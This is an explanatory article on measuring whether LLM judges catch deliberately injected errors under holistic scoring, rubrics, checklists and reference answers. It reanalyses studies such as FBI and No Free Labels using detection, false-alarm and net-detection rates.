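# How rubrics, checklists and reference answers change whether model judges detect injected errors

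## How do you test whether a model judge notices an error?

A model judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades or compares answers, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges because human marking is slow and expensive. The judges' marks help determine leaderboard rankings and which models are released, and are sometimes used to train models to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge overlooks mistakes, it distorts the rankings, the release decisions and the training.

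The prompt for a model judge can ask for a single overall score. It can also supply written criteria, yes/no questions or a correct answer for comparison, or tell the judge to name the errors before scoring. The most direct way to test whether any of these additions helps the judge notice errors is to deliberately insert errors into the text it scores.

A researcher copies a correct answer and puts one known mistake, the injected error, into the copy. The judge grades both versions under the same instruction, ideally in separate calls so that neither grade can influence the other. If the copy scores lower, the error is the most likely reason, because nothing else changed. The procedure comes from software testing, where engineers put small faults into working code to see whether their tests catch them.

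Developers more often validate a judge by showing that its scores agree with human ratings than by injecting errors. This is useful, but as Collot, Fraser and colleagues note in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), agreement statistics measure consistency with another source of labels, not accuracy against the truth. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating model answers, evaluators were more satisfied with longer and more formally structured answers, but the density of information hid contradictions and factual errors. A judge could match such ratings closely and miss the same errors. When researchers inject an error, they know the right verdict beforehand and don't need human ratings to supply it, but the test covers only the kinds of error they thought to plant.

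### One slip under five instructions

For example, a problem might ask how much change Mira gets from a £50 note when she buys six notebooks at £4 each. The clean answer reads, "Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 24 pounds. 50 − 24 = 26, so Mira gets £26." The flawed copy is the same except that its second sentence reads, "50 − 24 = 36, so Mira gets £36."

| Instruction | Request to the judge | What must happen for the slip to cost marks |
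|---|---|---|
| Holistic scoring | Score this answer from 1 to 10. | The judge redoes the subtraction unprompted. |
| Rubric | Give up to 4 points for the method, 4 for accurate arithmetic and 2 for a clear final statement. | The judge checks the sums when it reaches the arithmetic criterion, and deducts. |
| Checklist | Answer yes or no. Does the answer work out the cost of six notebooks? Does it subtract that cost from £50? Does it state an amount in pounds? | The list needs another question, on whether the amount is right. All three of these get an honest yes. |
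| Reference answer | The correct answer is £26. Score this answer from 1 to 10 against it. | The judge sees that 36 is not 26. |
| Error listing | List every error in this answer, then score it from 1 to 10. | The judge finds the slip, and the score then reflects it. |

Holistic scoring means giving one overall score with no listed criteria and no reference answer. A rubric is a written set of criteria or score descriptions that the judge must apply. A checklist is a list of yes/no questions about the answer, and often a model writes a new one for each task. A reference answer is any answer that the prompt presents as correct; a person or a model may have written it, and it may be wrong. In error listing, the judge names the errors it finds before it gives a score. Designers combine these methods, for instance by giving the judge both a rubric and a reference answer.

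The terms "rubric" and "checklist" are not used consistently. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" for any structured set of explicit criteria. It calls a rubric "analytic" when it scores several dimensions separately and "atomic" when it consists of yes/no items, so a checklist counts as one kind of rubric. Separating the two terms is useful here because they give the judge different tasks. A judge applying a rubric criterion such as "accurate arithmetic" has to decide where to look and how good the work is, whereas a checklist question only requires it to decide whether one particular thing is true.

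### Detection, false alarms and strictness

The obvious statistic is the detection rate: the share of answers with an injected error that the judge penalises. On its own it is nearly useless, since a judge that penalises everything scores 100%. The test needs a control, and the usual one is a harmless change, an edit such as a paraphrase that should not lower the score. The share of harmless changes that the judge penalises is the false-alarm rate, and

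net detection = detection rate − false-alarm rate.

Suppose a judge grades 100 flawed answers and 100 harmless changes. Under a lenient prompt, it penalises 50 of the flawed answers and 10 of the harmless changes, so its net detection, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points. With "be strict, and look for any fault" added to the prompt, it penalises 80 flawed answers and 40 harmless changes. Detection rises from 50% to 80%, but net detection stays at 40 points because the judge also raises 30 more false alarms.

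In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 single faults, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test, in verified runs of AI agents working on simulated hospital records. Six judges saw the correct runs and the faulty copies separately. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Net detection, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, was −0.01 for faults that left the final answer unchanged, which no judge could have seen, and only 0.01 for faults that changed it. A reader given only the detection rate would have concluded that the judges caught around half the faults. When the judges saw the agent's full record and were told to examine each step, net detection rose to 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%.

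Ghafouri counts a flag on a clean run as a false alarm. This works when the judge gives an absolute verdict, safe or unsafe. But when a detection means "scored lower than the clean answer", the clean answer can't produce a false alarm because it can't score lower than itself. The natural control is then an answer with a harmless change.

Statisticians call the same subtraction Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing. Collot and colleagues point out that if two models truly differ by 10 percentage points in how often they make some error, a judge with a net detection of 0.4 will show a difference of 4 points on average. They also compare two judges on naturally occurring violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of acceptable answers, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge had higher accuracy because violations made up only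 8.3% of the sample, but the first had higher net detection, at 0.61 against 0.49. Rarity also matters in deployment, where Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

Net detection can still rise just because a judge has become stricter. If a judge gives each answer a suspicion score and penalises those above a threshold, a very high threshold keeps both rates near zero. Lowering it can then raise net detection, even though the scores separate flawed answers from sound ones no better than before. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity in side-by-side comparisons. A stricter prompt made judges less likely to prefer one of two equally good answers, which could reflect a moved threshold, a poorer representation of the content or both, and two prompts were too few to tell. A gain in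 net detection is useful whatever its source to someone who only needs the judge to penalise flawed answers and spare sound ones, but it is weaker evidence that the instruction made the judge better at telling them apart.

### Three ways to count a detection

"The judge penalises the error" can mean at least three things. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used all three meanings, each with a different family of prompts.

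| Count | A detection is when | Result for a judge that checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score drop | the flawed answer scores lower than the clean one, with each graded alone | 0% if it always gives the same score; more if its scores vary at random |
| Comparison | the judge sees both answers and picks the clean one | 50% if it picks at random and may not declare a tie |
| Less than full marks | the flawed answer gets anything below the top score | 100% if it never gives the top score |

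The right-hand column shows why the rates are not comparable. Suppose a judge gives both notebook answers 8 out of 10 because it marks down their terse style and misses the error. This is a miss if detection means a drop in score, but a detection if it means any score below full marks. Studies with reference answers often use the full-marks count, because the clean answer often serves as the reference and so has no score. A comparison between judging with and without a reference can therefore easily be a comparison between two ways of counting.

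Side-by-side comparison also makes the task easier, since the judge can look for differences between two texts instead of checking one from scratch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. Most of the bugs occurred naturally in code written by language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified both versions of a design correctly 94% of the time when it saw them separately, and picked the correct version in both orders 98% of the time when it saw them together. In side-by-side comparison, however, weaker models were sensitive to the order of the designs. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs when the two designs swapped places.

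A judge can also be right by luck. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) wrote answers that cited a technical standard after it had been replaced, and paired each with an identical answer dated before the replacement existed, when the citation was correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever the answer's date, so it would have had a high detection rate despite also flagging correct citations. Some researchers count a detection only when the judge's stated reason is right. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

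A coarse scoring scale can also hide an error that the judge noticed. If a judge's assessment of an answer falls from 4.4 to 3.8 on a five-point scale but it can give only whole numbers, it gives a 4 both times. On a ten-point scale, the same assessments become 8.8 and 7.6, which round to 9 and 8, so the drop is visible. The problem is worse when scores bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of ordinary answers, with no injected errors. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so more than four in ten pairs were ties. Scores clustered near the top of the scale.

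A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The same study had judges repeat their ratings ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. With more steps on the scale, this noise is more likely to be mistaken for a reaction to the error, and a paraphrase can change the score as easily as an error can. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges matched human scores more closely on a 0–5 scale than on 0–10 or 0–100 scales, though matching human scores is not the same as detecting errors.

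### When the planted error is missing, distorted or harmless

All of these rates assume that the planted error is really there. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a case where it was not. In a test similar to error injection, a language model wrote a true and a false answer about a passage of Turkish text, and three judges had to tell them apart. The model wrote the false answer from scratch instead of altering the true one. One judge, GLM, had a selection accuracy of about 0.64, compared with 0.96 on an English benchmark, and the gap appeared with both 50 and 500 items. When Gemini wrote the false answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's answers in particular.

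Ballı then read the items and found that a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies had also cut DeepSeek's false answers to about two words. Of these "errors", 81.0% were the beginnings of pleasantries such as "of course", 12.2% repeated the true answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı separated the limits and tightened the writing prompt, 98.8% were proper false answers and GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's items rose to 1.00, which showed that the apparent weakness had come from the faulty items.

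The same fault distorted the measurement of a real preference. Ballı also offered each judge two identical answers, except that one began with a bullet point. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version for 81% of Turkish answers with sixteen or more words, but for only 43% of those with one or two words, so the truncated items made its preference for bullets look like a mild dislike.

Ballı's explanation relies on the idea of a test oracle, which is software engineers' term for a mechanical procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If a script makes the error by changing the first number in a sentence, a string comparison shows whether anything changed. Ballı tried this on 50 sentences, 20 of which the script had deliberately left alone, and the comparison classified all 50 correctly. If a model writes the wrong answer freely, no such check exists, so a person has to read the answer.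 The evidence comes from one pipeline and one type of fault, but the reasoning applies to any comparison of grading instructions. When a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, a judge can "catch" it only by raising a false alarm, so a test set full of such errors favours the strictest instruction.

A string comparison shows that the text changed, but not that its meaning did. Turning "£26" into "£26.00" alters the string, and no judge should deduct for it. Software testers call a code change that leaves a program's behaviour the same an equivalent mutant. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) notes that no method can weed out all of them, because it is in general undecidable whether two programs behave identically. Even a few can greatly distort the measured miss rate. Mahmud began with 120 pairs, and in six of them the "buggy" design did the same thing as the correct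 one and failed its test only because of a quirk of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had missed.

*MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing judges, requires each type of alteration to come with the verdict that ought to follow and the checks it must pass. Ballı's remedy is simpler: read fifteen to twenty items from every condition before computing anything, and report their length and the share that are degenerate. The number comes from a formula. To see at least one bad item with confidence *C* when a share *p* of items is bad, one must read

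*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

items, which gives 13 for 99% confidence and a 30% fault rate, and 44 for a 10% rate. At 5%, the rate in Mahmud's original set, the same formula asks for about 90. For faults that sparse it makes more sense to start with the errors that most judges missed, since harmless ones will collect there.

Even a valid injected error may be too easy to detect. Mahmud had both a natural bug and an injected one, such as a single altered operator, for each of 42 hardware designs. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 injected ones, while their false alarm rates on the correct versions were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that an injected bug changes one visible token, whereas a bug written by a language model sits inside code generated to look right. Judges may therefore detect injected errors more often than they would detect natural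 ones.

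## What did the first side-by-side test of grading instructions find?

Doddapaneni and colleagues ran the first large experiment that planted errors in answers and had judges grade the same answers under many different instructions. The main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, missed more errors with a rubric than when it scored answers and explained its scores without one. It missed far fewer when given a correct reference answer.

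The experiment dates from 2024 and used five judges from 2023 or 2024. Far stronger models now exist, so the miss rates are a poor guide to how often a current judge overlooks an error. The comparison between instructions remains more relevant, but the instructions differed in more than the guidance they gave. The scoring scale varied between instructions, the researchers did not always count detections in the same way, and some instructions led the judge to raise far more false alarms than others.

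### How the researchers built the test set

To build their test set, FBI, the researchers collected 1,809 English prompts from six public test sets and sorted them by hand into four abilities: long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. They sampled 100 prompts for each ability, added maths problems from two standard collections, and wrote 200 more prompts to suit particular instruction-following errors. GPT-4-Turbo's answers served as the clean answers. The researchers checked a random quarter of them and found most were correct.

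GPT-4-Turbo also made the errors, working from a separate instruction for each of 22 categories.

| Ability | Answers with an error | Categories of error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Grammar, spelling, inconsistent tone or terms, muddled chronology, incoherence, vagueness |
| Factual questions | 483 | Wrong fact in place of a right one, wrong name, added falsehood, wrong number, negated fact, missing fact |
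| Instruction following | 379 | Doing less than the prompt asks, doing more, ignoring the format, ignoring the required order, making wrong assumptions |
| Reasoning | 494 | Miscalculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer after correct working, wrong unit, wrong formula |

Models can fail at inserting errors, as Ballı's truncated answers showed. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes made the wrong kind of change or described an error it had not put into the answer. Seventeen graduate students therefore checked every altered answer against the clean one, using a tool that highlighted the differences, and accepted an error only if they thought it should lower the score.

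Another 516 harmless changes bring the total to 2,400 altered answers. Some of the 516 were intended as errors, but the students thought they should not affect the score. The rest are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of those.

### What happened when GPT-4-Turbo got a rubric

GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers under eleven prompts. Five asked it to score one answer at a time, five asked it to compare two answers, and one gave it a reference answer. None of them had it work through yes/no questions or list errors before scoring. (The "checklists" in the paper's title are the 22 error categories.)

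Some prompts named a single quality to judge, called an axis, which the researchers matched to the type of question. For factual questions, the axis was hallucination, or whether the answer contained made-up content. The table gives the miss rate, which is the share of injected errors the judge did not penalise, and the false-alarm rate on the harmless changes.

| Instruction to GPT-4-Turbo | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning | False alarms |
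|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| Holistic, with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| Rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Named axis | 83% | 74% | 75% | 38% | 4% |
| Named axis and rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 3% |
| Reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

(For the named axis on reasoning the paper prints 43%, but its own counts, 186 misses in 494 answers, give 38%.)

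The rubric raised the miss rate for all four abilities by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with holistic scoring with an explanation. Naming an axis had almost the same effect, with or without a rubric. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that added criteria may make an evaluation more thorough without helping the judge detect subtle errors.

The scoring scale could instead explain the result. Under the rubric prompts, the judge gave a score from 1 to 3, so it could not make a small deduction. The paper gives no scale for holistic scoring, but it was probably out of 10, because the paper's reference prompt had a maximum of 10 and came from the same earlier study as the holistic prompts.

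The researchers tested this by widening the rubric's scale to 1–5. Misses fell from 85% to 76% on long-form writing, from 73% to 69% on factual questions, from 80% to 72% on instruction following and from 33% to 30% on reasoning. The wider scale closed roughly a third of the gap to holistic scoring with an explanation, but only a fifth on factual questions. When the prompt also named an axis, widening the scale reduced misses on long-form writing from 86% to 73% and made little difference elsewhere. A ten-point rubric might have closed more of the gap, but the researchers did not try one. The prompts also came from three earlier papers, so their wording varied along with the guidance.

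One comparison in the paper holds the scale fixed, so the scale can't explain the results. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade, scored answers out of 5 using a reference answer and either a general rubric or one written for the type of task. The specific rubric raised its miss rate from 46% to 62% on factual questions, from 41% to 51% on long-form writing and from 46% to 53% on instruction following, but lowered it from 18% to 12% on reasoning. The judge may simply have become more lenient, which can't be checked because the paper reports false alarms for only one of the two rubrics.

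### Rubrics also removed most of the false alarms

False-alarm rates are available for GPT-4-Turbo, and they change the result considerably. The judge penalised 29% of harmless changes under holistic scoring with an explanation, but only 4% with the rubric. The rubric made it less likely to deduct marks for anything. A coarse scale would have the same effect, because it hides small reactions to paraphrases as well as to errors.

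The paper does not calculate net detection, but its tables contain the figures needed to do so. The table below gives net detection for each prompt, in percentage points. The last column pools all 1,884 errors.

| Instruction to GPT-4-Turbo | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, score only | 10 | 16 | 12 | 61 | 25 |
| Holistic, with explanation | 14 | 17 | 14 | 46 | 22 |
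| Rubric | 11 | 23 | 16 | 63 | 29 |
| Named axis | 13 | 22 | 21 | 58 | 29 |
| Named axis and rubric | 11 | 21 | 20 | 60 | 28 |
| Reference answer | 37 | 52 | 14 | 59 | 42 |

On this measure, the rubric does slightly better than holistic scoring with an explanation, except on long-form writing. I don't think this is enough to prove that the rubric helps.

The six-point lead on factual questions has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, assuming the answers are independent draws. Across all errors, the lead is between six and seven points, with a margin of about five. These figures don't support the idea that the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

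A deduction was also better evidence of a factual error when the judge had a rubric. Under holistic scoring with an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo marked down 46% of factual errors and 29% of harmless changes, a ratio of only 1.6. With the rubric, the rates were 27% and 4%, a ratio of nearly seven. But the judge with the rubric still failed to mark down 73% of factual errors, so it would be of little use to a developer who needs to catch them.

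The two holistic prompts make a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in whether they ask for an explanation. On long-form writing, asking for one raised detection from 27% to 43%, but false alarms also rose from 17% to 29%, so most of the gain came from stricter grading. On reasoning, asking for an explanation lowered net detection from 61 to 46 points. Explanations sometimes described an error that was not reflected in the score.

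The net figures are rough for three reasons. First, the paper gives only one false-alarm rate per prompt, pooled over all four abilities. If paraphrasing a calculation rarely moves the score and paraphrasing an essay often does, the table understates net detection for reasoning and overstates it for long-form writing. Second, a paraphrase rewrites the whole answer, while many injected errors change only a few words, so paraphrasing may affect the score more than the rewording involved in an error does. Third, the paper reports how often a harmless change left the score unaffected, but it doesn't specify how it counted paraphrases that scored higher than the clean answer. If it counted them as affected, the actual false-alarm rates are lower.

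### Which errors the rubric lost

The results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the rubric with holistic scoring that includes an explanation, using the paper's counts and the same pooled false-alarm rates.

| Injected error | Detected, holistic | Detected, rubric | Net, holistic | Net, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the prompt asks | 62% | 78% | 33 | 74 |
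| Miscalculation | 75% | 68% | 46 | 64 |
| Incoherence | 90% | 52% | 61 | 48 |
| Doing less than the prompt asks | 57% | 8% | 28 | 4 |
| Missing fact | 36% | 1% | 7 | −3 |
| Muddled chronology | 25% | 0% | −4 | −4 |
| Spelling | 20% | 4% | −9 | 0 |

Some of the detections that the rubric appeared to lose were noise. Under holistic scoring, GPT-4-Turbo lowered the score for 20% of answers with spelling errors, but it did so even more often for answers with harmless changes. With the rubric, the rate for spelling errors fell to 4%.

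Other losses were real. GPT-4-Turbo lowered the score for 57 of the 100 answers that did less than the prompt asked, but for only 8 when it used the rubric. With the rubric, it got better at penalising answers that did too much, though that category has only 50 items. The two changes largely cancel out in the instruction-following average, so net detection there seems hardly to change.

### How much of the reference answer's lead is real?

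Miss rates were lowest when judges had a reference answer, but the researchers scored that prompt with the full-marks count. This treats any score below 10 out of 10 as a detection, so it favours strict judges. For the other single-answer prompts, they counted a detection only if the score dropped.

Subtracting false alarms corrects for part of this, because the researchers applied the same full-marks rule to the harmless changes. GPT-4-Turbo withheld full marks from 37% of them. On factual questions, its net detection with the reference was still 52 points, against 17 for holistic scoring with an explanation and 23 for the rubric, so most of the reference's advantage remains. On instruction following, the advantage disappears, with net detection at 14 points for both the reference and an explanation alone. Even when given the correct answer, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 39 of the 49 answers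 that ignored the required order.

The size of the deductions suggests that the reference helped on reasoning, although it scored 59 points there and the rubric scored 63. Of the 494 reasoning answers with an error, 419 scored below 8 out of 10, and probably few paraphrases lost that much. Long-form deductions were much smaller. Of the 392 flawed long-form answers that lost marks, 215 lost only one mark, so the high detection rate there depends heavily on counting a 9 as a detection. The paper does not give the spread of scores for harmless changes, which would show whether a lower cut-off better separated flawed answers from harmlessly changed ones.

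The other judges show how misleading the full-marks count can be. The table gives their results on factual questions with a reference answer.

| Judge | Factual errors penalised | Harmless changes penalised | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89% | 37% | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% | 67% | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 87% | 12 |
| Prometheus 2 | 38% | 62% | −24 |

Llama 3 70B had the lowest miss rate of any judge in the study. Doddapaneni and colleagues were suspicious of this result, read some of its gradings, and found that it rarely gave full marks even to very good answers. Prometheus 2 was more likely to mark down a harmless change than a factual error, probably because a paraphrase differs from the reference in most of its wording, while an answer with one wrong fact is otherwise identical to it.

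That near-copying also makes FBI an unusually easy test for a judge with a reference. The flawed answer matches the reference word for word except where the error is, so the judge can find the error by comparing the two. In ordinary use, a correct answer rarely shares its reference's wording, so the judge has to decide which differences matter.

Without a reference answer, the other judges did worse than GPT-4-Turbo on factual questions. Under holistic scoring with an explanation, Claude 3 Opus missed 84% of factual errors and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73%. Gemini penalised 27% of factual errors and 29% of harmless changes, so its deductions did not distinguish between the two. The paper reports a 95% miss rate for Llama 3 70B, but its counts of 385 misses among 443 scored answers give 87%.

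### Naming an axis helped in side-by-side comparison

Extra guidance had a different effect when GPT-4-Turbo compared the clean answer with the flawed one. The judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and could choose either answer or call them equally good. The researchers counted a miss unless it chose the clean answer both times. Two of the five prompts also included detailed rules for the comparison, which serve the same purpose as a rubric in scoring.

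| Comparison prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning | Harmless pairs called equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 73% | 52% | 83% | 36% | 93% |
| With explanation | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 74% |
| Rules | 75% | 63% | 68% | 41% | 74% |
| Named axis | 64% | 44% | 59% | 27% | 71% |
| Named axis and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |

The paper concludes that detailed rules can make comparisons more reliable, but the improvement in its results came from naming an axis. With rules alone, GPT-4-Turbo did no better than when it was asked for an explanation, and its misses on factual questions rose from 46% to 63%. Naming an axis lowered misses for every ability. Adding rules to the axis raised some miss rates and lowered others, by at most five percentage points.

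The axis mainly made the judge more consistent. When the prompt asked for an explanation but gave no axis, GPT-4-Turbo gave conflicting verdicts on 209 of the 528 long-form pairs when the order of the answers changed. With an axis, that number fell to 135, and the number of pairs where it chose the clean answer in both orders rose from 121 to 192. The share of harmless pairs that it called equal fell by only three percentage points, so there is little sign that the judge improved by becoming stricter.

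Net detection would make every comparison prompt here look worse than it is. The judge is credited with a detection only if it chooses the clean answer in both orders, but on a harmless pair any verdict other than a tie counts against it, even a preference for the paraphrase.

In one category, the judge preferred the flawed answer more often when it had guidance. GPT-4-Turbo compared 81 pairs in which one answer made an incorrect assumption about the instruction. It preferred that answer in both orders 25 times when it gave only a verdict, 43 times when it also gave an explanation, and 65 times when it was given an axis and rules. Either the guidance led it to reward the extra material that came with these assumptions, or some of these answers were better than the originals and the students should not have accepted them as errors.

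### Newer tests have not repeated the comparison

No one appears to have published a rerun of FBI's text items with judges from 2025 or 2026, but later researchers have adopted its method. *MAWILE* lists FBI among the work it builds on. The closest successor, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), shares authors with FBI and plants errors in material for judges that read both images and text. It reports that these judges missed more than half of the errors in some cases, had particular trouble with fine spatial details, and often overlooked statements that contradicted the image. It also found that comparing two outputs was more reliable than the alternatives.

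*BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges across languages. It uses alterations that a script can make in any of the languages: cutting off the end of an answer, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, removing names, or padding it with repeated sentences. Padding makes an answer longer but worse, so it exposes judges that reward length.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in scientific papers and measures how many of them AI reviewers point out. It tests more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a subset of 24 papers. The reviewers write comments instead of grading, so the results can't show how a rubric or a reference would change a score. A manual audit of 40 planted errors that had passed automatic checks found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors.

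FBI's data and code are public, so a rerun with current judges would be fairly easy. To determine the rubric's effect, the rerun would need to use the same scoring scale for every prompt, grade the clean answer separately in the reference condition too, and report false alarms for each ability.

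## Why does a correct reference answer help most on maths and factual questions?

In FBI, a correct reference answer raised GPT-4-Turbo's net detection of factual errors by 35 points over holistic scoring with an explanation, but did not improve its detection of errors in instruction following. This is probably because a judge without a reference must first work out or recall the right answer, then check whether the answer it is grading agrees. A reference removes the first step, which helps most when the judge would often get that step wrong and the second is easy. Maths and factual questions tend to fit both conditions, because the right answer may be hard to find but is usually short and easy to recognise.

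In one finance test question, for example, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question asks how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. A judge without a reference has to identify the simplified treatment that accounting rules allow for low-value assets, spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, take nine months' worth ($7,875), and subtract the $3,000 already paid to get the $4,875 she still has to record. A judge with the reference mostly needs to check whether the response contains $7,875 and $4,875.

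### A simple model of solving and comparing

Let *k* be the chance that the judge can solve an item by itself. Let *a* be its detection rate on the items it can solve, and *g* its detection rate on the items it can't, where it has little to go on except how plausible the answer looks. Then

detection without a reference = *k*·*a* + (1 − *k*)·*g*.

With a correct reference, the judge only compares, and it detects errors at some rate *c* that doesn't depend on *k*. Subtracting the first rate from the second and rearranging gives

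gain from the reference = (*c* − *a*) + (1 − *k*)·(*a* − *g*).

The first term is the benefit on questions the judge could have solved anyway, where comparing is a little more reliable than solving and checking. The second term, which is usually larger, comes from the questions it can't solve. The table uses made-up values of *a* = 0.9, *g* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.95.

| Share of items the judge can solve | Detection without a reference | Detection with a reference | Gain |
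|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A judge that solves a problem incorrectly may also reject a correct answer, so a reference should reduce false alarms too. The formula also works for net detection if *a*, *g* and *c* are net rates.

The relevant *k* is the judge's chance of solving the questions whose answers contain errors, which may be lower than its chance on the whole test. Models make most of their natural mistakes on hard questions, which the judge is also more likely to get wrong. With injected errors, however, some model has usually already solved the question to produce the clean answer. In FBI that model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge. This may be why it caught three quarters of the reasoning errors without a reference and only 13 points more with one. Tests with injected errors may therefore understate how much a reference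 helps with natural errors. But FBI's flawed answers also matched the reference almost word for word, which made comparison unusually easy and increased the reference's measured benefit.

### GPT-4 could be misled on problems it could solve

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of references in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers that two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, gave to ten maths questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements, and they counted a failure when it called a wrong answer correct. The errors were the models' own mistakes, not injected ones.

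GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt, 6 times when prompted to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times with a reference answer. The fall from 14 to 3 is large even for such a small test, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The researchers didn't report how often GPT-4 called a right answer wrong, so these figures aren't enough to calculate its net detection.

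Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then pasted its solution into the grading prompt as the reference answer. The reference therefore contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't produce by itself, but GPT-4 had written it without seeing the answers it would later grade. In one example, GPT-4 solved an elementary problem correctly when asked separately but graded answers to it incorrectly because those answers were misleading. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first did not fully prevent this. In many cases, its own working then contained exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading.

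This complicates the model above, because seeing a wrong answer can lower a judge's *k*. A judge may therefore benefit from a reference even on questions it could solve alone. In the formula, *a* would then be well below *c*.

### Finance questions that the judge could not answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the mechanism more directly by recording which questions each judge could answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, each of which took about an hour to create and verify. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected references. They then collected answers to all 200 questions from six models, so these errors were also natural rather than injected. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking it wrong if any part was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14%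 on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. They could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. In the pairwise task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one.

The paper measures agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

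kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. When a judge grades answers one at a time and exactly half of them are wrong, kappa equals net detection.

The table gives the pairwise results from the paper's April 2026 revision. In each cell, the first figure is for questions the judge had answered correctly itself, and the second is for questions it had not.

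| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

As the model predicts, a human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa more on questions it couldn't answer (by 0.53) than on questions it could (by 0.14). When GPT-4o graded one answer at a time, its kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it couldn't answer and from 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

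The assumption that *c* stays constant holds less well. With a human reference, Llama 3.3 70B chose between answers almost equally well whether or not it could answer the question itself. But the other four judges had lower kappa on the questions they had got wrong, and Yi's fell from 0.77 to 0.56. The reference for a hard question can also be hard to apply, especially when the solution has several steps.

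The human references reduced both the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted and the share of right answers that they rejected, so they did more than make the judges stricter. The content of the reference mattered too. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with the right human reference, 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

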